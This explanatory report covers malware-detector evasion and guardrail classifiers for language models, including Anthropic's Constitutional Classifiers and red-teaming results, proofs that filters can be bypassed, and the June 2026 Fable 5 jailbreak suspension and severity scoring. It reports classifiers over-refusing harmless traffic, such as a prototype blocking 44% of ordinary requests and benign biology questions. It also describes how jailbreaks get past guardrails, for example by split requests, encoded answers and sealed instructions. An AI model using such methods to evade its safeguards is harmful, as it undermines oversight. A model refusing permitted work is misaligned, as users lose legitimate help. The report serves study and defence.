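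A monotonic model, however, cannot count any feature as evidence that a file is harmless. Suppose a backup program encrypts and deletes files, as ransomware does, and also has the menus and help text of ordinary software. If its features include all those of a piece of ransomware, the model must score it at least as high. The detector's maker can then either accept the false positive or raise the threshold and miss the ransomware.

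*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested a version of MalConv without negative weights. Only 0.6% of files evaded it through added content, but its accuracy on unaltered files was 89.4%, compared with 94.1% for the original, and the share of malware it missed rose from 2.8% to 11.2%. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) started with a fully monotonic network and loosened the restriction to try to recover accuracy.

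The altered MalConv was not monotonic. MalConv pads short files with a special value, which the network had learned to treat as slightly malicious, so an attacker could lower the score by replacing the padding with harmless content. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the weakness to the lookup table. Swapping one byte for another does not necessarily increase the values passed to later layers, so positive weights in those layers cannot guarantee that the score will not fall. Later attacks evaded the network by appending content.

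The choice of features matters for the same reason. Quiring and colleagues gave their monotonic model counts of certain byte patterns instead of relative frequencies. If a suspicious pattern makes up 10 of a file's 1,000 patterns, its frequency is 1%. After an attacker adds 9,000 harmless patterns, the frequency falls to 0.1%, but the count is still 10.

A monotonic model gives no protection when the attacker can remove or disguise features, as Ceschin and Botacin did by encrypting the malware. An attack by Lucas and colleagues, reviewed in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), rewrites and moves the program's instructions while keeping their effect. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) therefore guarantees robustness only under a stated threat model. A designer can either use any classifier with only features that are hard for the attacker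 to modify, or use a monotonic classifier with features that the attacker can only increase. The paper also proves that any classifier robust to a given threat model is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably processed features. Its method, ERDALT, learns that processing together with the classifier, so the designer does not have to find the right features by hand.

### Training on altered malware

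Adversarial training is a less restrictive defence. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, retraining on altered ransomware reduced the success rate of a new attack from 12% to 8%. In 2019 CrowdStrike paired each EMBER file with a copy that had random text added at the end, and penalised a neural network for representing the two differently. The network became harder to fool with random text, but too strong a penalty made it worse at its ordinary task. The company tested only random text, not text chosen to mislead the network, and did not test its own product.

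CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes a system that generates millions of altered malware files that still run, for use in training. In an experiment on data chosen to resemble real cases, adding such files raised the detection rate from 80% to 90% without increasing false positives. CrowdStrike did not publish the files or the false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot check the result or compare it with the contests.

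In June 2025, researchers outside such companies gained a newer public benchmark, *EMBER2024* (2025), which provides features and labels for more than 3.2 million files in six formats, along with 14 trained detectors. It includes a separate set of evasive malware, which its creators believe is the first of its kind. Researchers can therefore test a detector on malware that has evaded other detectors, as well as on files they have altered themselves.

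## Classifiers that guard language models

A guardrail classifier screens the text going into or coming out of a language model and blocks what it scores as harmful, much as antivirus software scans a file before anyone runs it. An attacker has to get a forbidden request past both the classifier and the model's own safety training, and still receive a useful answer.

### Where the classifier sits

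Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so the same network writes answers and determines whether to refuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets around such safeguards. A guardrail classifier is a separate model with its own score and threshold, so its operator can retrain it or move the threshold without changing the chatbot.

An input classifier scores the request before the chatbot answers, so it can't base its score on the answer. An output classifier scores only the answer, so it may misclassify one written in a code that the request set up. An exchange classifier scores the request and the answer together.

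Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much each layer of defense helped protect Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break its safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a version without safety training and 14% against one with trained refusals. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and then adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them.

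### Why the classifier and the chatbot can disagree

A guardrail has to score every request, so it is usually smaller than the chatbot to keep running costs low. The chatbot may therefore be able to process a request in a rare language or a cipher that the guardrail can't. The guardrail then scores the request as harmless, and the chatbot answers it. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems that detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, and achieved evasion rates of up to 100%.

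A gap in computing time can be enough to cause such a failure, as Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. In the best-known design, opening the message requires calculating

$$a^{2^t} \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the product of two large primes. Without the primes, the only known way is to square a number $t$ times in a row. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the last. The sender knows the primes, which allow a shortcut, and so can seal the message quickly.

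Suppose a prompt contains a harmful instruction sealed in this way. A language model that runs for long enough can unseal the instruction and follow it, but a much faster filter cannot detect that it is there. The theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts and a language model for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The theorem covers only filters that accept innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes the trivial filter that rejects everything.

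The theorem shows only that such a language model can exist. Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way, though they point out that contrived flaws in cryptography have foreshadowed real attacks. An operator could close the gap by making the filter as powerful as the chatbot, but that would cost about as much as running a second chatbot, and someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

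Ball and colleagues also proved a result about output filters that holds even if the filter runs longer than the chatbot. It applies when the harm is hard to recognise from the answer, as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Instructions for making a known chemical weapon are probably easier to recognise.

### Training from written rules

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A classifier trained without the permitted categories would refuse too many harmless requests.

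Sharma and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write requests in each category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, without changing their meaning. A language model also invented new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The researchers added harmless material from contractors and trained language models on the whole collection to act as classifiers. The method resembles adversarial training because many of the examples are disguised requests with correct labels. The researchers can cover a new threat by editing the rules and generating more examples.

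The output classifier has a harder task, because chatbots display their answers as they write them. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ tokens of a text with $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if not. The sum penalizes wrong estimates at every point in the text. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, continues to train the classifier on its original task, predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting.

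When the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system cuts the answer off, sometimes too late. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, a user would have seen harmful text before the cut-off in 117 cases.

### Two months of attacks on the prototype

The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of forbidden requests, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one, and that the classifiers limit the novice to detailed answers for 60% of the steps and partial answers for the rest. The average success rate with the classifiers is then 77% per step. For a 20-step process, the novice's chance of completing every step is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%,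 without the classifiers, and $0.77^{20}$, or about 0.5%, with them. The model treats the steps as independent and gives the novice one try at each, whereas a real novice could ask again after a failure.

To test the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 actively participated. They received a description of the system's design and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. The 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Anthropic describes the effort as "over 3,000 hours".

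None of the 113 reports the participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, the best participant got answers to only six questions across all their reports combined. One report's apparent universal jailbreak had succeeded because of a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

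The grading probably overstated the participants' success. Some high-scoring answers were long and full of technical detail but not very useful, and some came from questions reworded until they were nearly harmless. A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A classifier with such a strict threshold is much harder to evade than one a company could deploy in a product.

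The researchers therefore built a second version, covering only chemical weapons, with more categories of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude's trained refusals alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

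The rise in refusals was about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The rise was larger for chemistry questions. The 4.4% comes from a fixed set of prompts, so it does not measure how well the second version would withstand attackers who adapt after each failure.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and participants got feedback from an automatic grader on whether each answer had enough detail. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total and held more than 300,000 chats.

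Nobody got all eight questions answered in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The public thus found in a week what the earlier participants had not found in two months, with a similar number of hours. The comparison is rough, because the questions were different and the earlier prototype had refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. Although a criminal might have more than a week, Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack because a criminal would have no grader and could check an answer only by following its instructions. The company would also normally watch for suspicious users and update the classifiers.

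### Judging the request and the answer together

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers split a harmful request into parts that each looked harmless, or had Claude disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not interpret it without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks also made Claude less capable. Its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

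The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the request and then, as Claude writes the answer, keeps scoring the answer in the context of the request. A disguise that works on the answer alone is harder to maintain when the classifier also has the request that explains it. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, mainly because it applied a larger model to the answers.

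To reduce the compute required, the researchers arranged classifiers in a two-stage cascade. A small classifier scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. A false positive in the first stage uses some extra compute but does not cause a refusal, so the first stage can have a low threshold. In the first version of the cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from there.

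### Probes on internal activations

The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. As a chatbot processes each token, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The probe is a weighted-sum classifier like the early spam filters, but its features are activations instead of word counts. Because the chatbot has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

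Training the probe raised a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations might begin identically and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore weighted the loss at each token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

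where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 1$, as in their experiments, a token with a score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then score the beginning as harmless at little cost, but incurs a heavy penalty for a confident false alarm. Averaging the scores prevents a single odd token from triggering a refusal.

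On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The two made partly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which computes

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

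For example, if the probe scores an exchange +2 and the classifier scores it −3, the final score is −0.25. If the threshold were zero, the system would let the answer through, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

The probe also reduces the disadvantage that Ball and colleagues described, because it uses the larger model's processing of the text and does not have to work out a disguised meaning independently. Their theorems cover filters without access to the model's internals, and do not establish that access would be enough. A probe can detect only what a weighted sum of the activations reveals. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a chatbot's output, but does not measure this separately.

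### What the successor achieved

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to make each system answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The first row of the table shows their own version of the 2025 design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Added computing (2025 design = 100) | Refusals of real traffic |
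|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. According to Anthropic, it would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4. This reduction is the best-supported of the improvements, since computing use is easy to measure.

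The evidence on security is weaker, and the counts of flaws are too small to rank the last three systems. During an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, participants found one high-risk flaw in the final system, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. If that system had been as easy to break as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This rough calculation treats the attempts as independent.

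The two-stage cascade also shows that a reward programme can miss jailbreaks. No participant found one that made the system answer all eight questions in full detail. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported in 2025. The researchers' version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.38% was an estimate from a small sample, whereas the 0.05% came from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026.

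At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that receives 10 million requests would refuse 5,000 of them. If ten of the 10 million were dangerous, at least 4,990 of the refusals would be false positives. Researchers in chemistry and biology would probably be wrongly refused more often than other users, because their harmless questions most resemble the forbidden ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

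### A proof that guardrails can always fail

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and first author of the agency's taxonomy of attacks, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. He adapted a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which shows that any sufficiently powerful fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. NIST announced Vassilev's result on 9 June 2026 as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

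The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It begins with the set of all prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Now choose a number $n$ and consider the statement

$$T: \text{ every program that outputs the prompt } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits.}$$

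Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so $T$ is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker could verify a proof of $T$ for a forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and outputs the corresponding prompt. Apart from a fixed part, this program contains only the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. But it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker can't verify $T$ for any forbidden prompt, although $T$ is true of infinitely many.

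Vassilev's argument, as written, does not establish its conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining that length. A guardrail whose only rule is to block every prompt is a counterexample, since no prompt evades it. The conclusion needs a further condition, such as Ball and colleagues' requirement that the guardrail let harmless prompts through.

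*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any automated guardrail that checks the programs an AI agent tries to run must either miss some dangerous programs or block some harmless ones, if what makes a program dangerous is its behaviour. The result concerns programs, so it does not apply directly to questions put to a chatbot.

Real chatbots accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, someone could list them all and label each one. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case and notes that Earth does not have enough resources to test every prompt. This is a practical limit rather than a logical one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) draws the same distinction for the plans of AI agents. With a time limit, a checker can always determine whether a plan follows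 the rules, but any checker that is always right must use nearly all of that time on some plans.

Experience supports Vassilev's conclusion better than his proof does. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. A proof that a bypass exists applies equally to both models and does not show how long it takes to find one.

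Vassilev acknowledges that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a bypass. He recommends that defenders search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a bypass take more resources than attackers have. But hours of red-teaming measure only the first attacker's effort. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the operator blocks it.

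## The Claude Fable 5 bypass report and suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic, three days after its launch because of a report that a guardrail had been bypassed. Anthropic had released the model with classifiers meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks, but researchers at Amazon got it to do some of the restricted work. Customers lost access for nearly three weeks. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the researchers had found anything dangerous.

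### From launch to suspension

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which the company rates as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use it. Fable 5 was for general use, and when its classifiers flagged a request, the system passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

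Claims of jailbreaks followed within days. One came from someone using the name Pliny the Liberator, although *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls that jailbreak "alleged". The security writer Bruce Schneier presented the jailbreaking of the model as fact in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported so far to be minor.

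The Amazon report had larger consequences. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models in the cloud, so it stood to lose from any restriction on them. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico report that Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June. According to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

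A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the company may not have acted on its own initiative. An Amazon spokesperson said only that it was "not uncommon" for governments to seek the company's advice on security risks, and that the company does not share the details.

Accounts of the following day conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Fortune heard a different version from someone who knew Anthropic's side. In that version, the company abruptly got a 90-minute deadline for taking the model down, and nobody had mentioned a national security threat before then.

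Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

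### The dispute over the Amazon report

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, but it was unclear what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised this with the company, and that Anthropic blocks access from inside China. People there could still get around the block by disguising their location.

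Whatever the evidence about China, the government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 is the Mythos model behind a set of safeguards, so a jailbreak that removed all of them would give any user the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the government's concern evidently extended beyond Anthropic's classifiers.

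Anthropic answered that the Amazon technique had released none of these special capabilities. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. A bypass adds little danger if an attacker can get the same result from a weaker model without one.

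Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped establish bug bounty programmes, supported Anthropic. She said she was the only outside expert to have read the report. According to Techzine (2026), she concluded that no jailbreak had taken place. The flaws in the test code were already publicly catalogued, and she regarded the work as routine for defenders. She and more than a hundred other security experts asked the US government to reverse the order. She argued that it hurt defenders more than attackers, who could still use open-weight and Chinese models.

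The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in the report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the technique might have produced dangerous answers about software whose flaws the weaker models cannot find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique capability, but Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and very few outsiders had read the report and could check the claim.

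Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement would make this claim more credible, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, but the account of that agreement comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic objected to the standard as well as to the facts. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, because every company's safeguards have such gaps. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The argument is sound but incomplete. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but a government that tolerates some jailbreaks still needs a way to tell which ones are serious.

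### The safety margin

Anthropic's answer to that problem depends on how it set the classifiers. In early July, it published the four groups into which the classifiers are meant to sort cybersecurity requests.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
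| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. It covers much of the low-risk group and some of the benign one. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected users to find it frustrating.

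A hypothetical example shows the effect of a margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and gives a request for malware 0.9, but an attacker disguises the request and lowers its score to 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would let the disguised request through, but a threshold of 0.3 would block it. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.7. If 300 out of 10,000 requests fall in that range and three of them are harmful, lowering the threshold stops those three and wrongly blocks the other 297.

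Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets through requests that the classifiers block only as a precaution. In the example, a trick that lowers scores by 0.1 would get a request scoring 0.35 past the threshold of 0.3, but would leave the malware request at 0.8.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

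Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in the minor category. This fits the vulnerabilities, since other models could also find them, but it fits the exploit code less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. However, it also says that minor jailbreaks sometimes reach "ambiguously harmful behavior", which might cover the exploit code. The company's statement of 12 June had mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

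The two dual-use groups are also hard for a classifier to separate, because the request does not usually reveal whether other models could find a particular flaw.

### The fix and its false positives

During the suspension, Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributes to CAISI only a general judgement that the safeguards are strong. Like SE Labs' test of the Cylance patch, the figure does not measure resistance to an adaptive attack.

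The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's table classes as benign. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder notes that users had complained that the model was too restrictive even before the fix. In the Resilient Cyber article, the writer describes triggering the classifier while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, after which the system switched him to Opus 4.8.

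A fallback disrupts the user less than a refusal, because the weaker model still answers, but the user loses the stronger model they had chosen. Outsiders also have trouble tracking the false-positive rate. The classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, and *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that the company can retune it without changing the model, so any measured rate may soon be out of date.

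A company can later allow some of the requests it first blocked, as happened with biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else, and because harmful work in this field often resembles legitimate research. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

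On 7 August Anthropic announced a revised classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to detail harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the revised classifier reduced fallbacks on biology questions by about 85%.

Most of the gain was in everyday health questions, clinical work and teaching. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it did not publish a detection rate. The 85% figure therefore measures the benefit to users but not any loss of security.

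### A score for severity

Anthropic complained in June that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which left governments with no standard for when to act. It began drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The system was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Spring and colleagues had previously applied CVSS to gradient descent.

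The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), asks four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models?
- **Breadth:** for how many different offensive tasks does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

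Reviewers add the four scores and convert the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it, for instance when a jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or when no fix is near. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and an attack copied from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

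In an invented example, a jailbreak makes a model find one type of flaw in web software. For simplicity, the example assumes that each question has a score from 0 to 4, and that totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 correspond to levels 1 to 4. At first the jailbreak saves experts some time, takes many retries, and is known only to a researcher who reported it in confidence. Someone then posts a polished version online that works on the first or second try. A year later, a free scanner finds the same flaws.

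| | Reported in confidence | Posted online | After the free scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | – |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 3 | – |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | – |
| Total | 4 | 10 | Scoring stops |
| Level | CJS-1 | CJS-3 | CJS-0 |

The model's behaviour is essentially the same in all three columns. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same discovery today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

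The Amazon report's score depends on the question that Anthropic and the government had disputed. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the capability gain is zero and the finding is only informational. The score is higher if the technique could have exposed flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The framework makes the disagreement easier to state, but someone still has to run the comparison and decide what counts as the same capability.

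### Who does the scoring

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to AI companies grading jailbreaks of their own products. Rich Barton-Cooper works at the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They argue that a company advertising how well its model withstands testing has a reason to understate a successful attack. They support the CJS draft, but want an independent body to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. CERT/CC has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

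Their article also describes the reporting channel that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the suspension. Anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. Participants in its paid programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons may not disclose their findings without permission, even after the flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had intervened over cybersecurity.

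Resilient Cyber raises the same credibility problem and a technical one. CVSS scores describe a flaw in isolation, and organisations that relied on them often fixed the wrong things first. Similarly, a jailbreak would get the same CJS score whether it worked on a customer-service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers, although the second case could do far more damage. The newsletter recommends moving the work to an independent standards group such as OWASP, which was already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

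An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, published the next version in November 2026 as version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind among the Forum's members. The framework's four ratings, scored from 0 to 3, closely match the CJS questions. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that two of them measure severity and two measure likelihood, and that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A ceiling addresses a weakness of simply adding the scores, which can give a high total to an easy, well-known jailbreak that offers attackers little. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. The objection about self-grading still applies because the Forum's members make the models.

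### Bypasses and misuse after the return

Reports of jailbreaks continued after Fable 5 came back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. Research by one of them used combinations of simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. By Anthropic's categories, these jailbreaks were more serious than anything in its account of the Amazon report.

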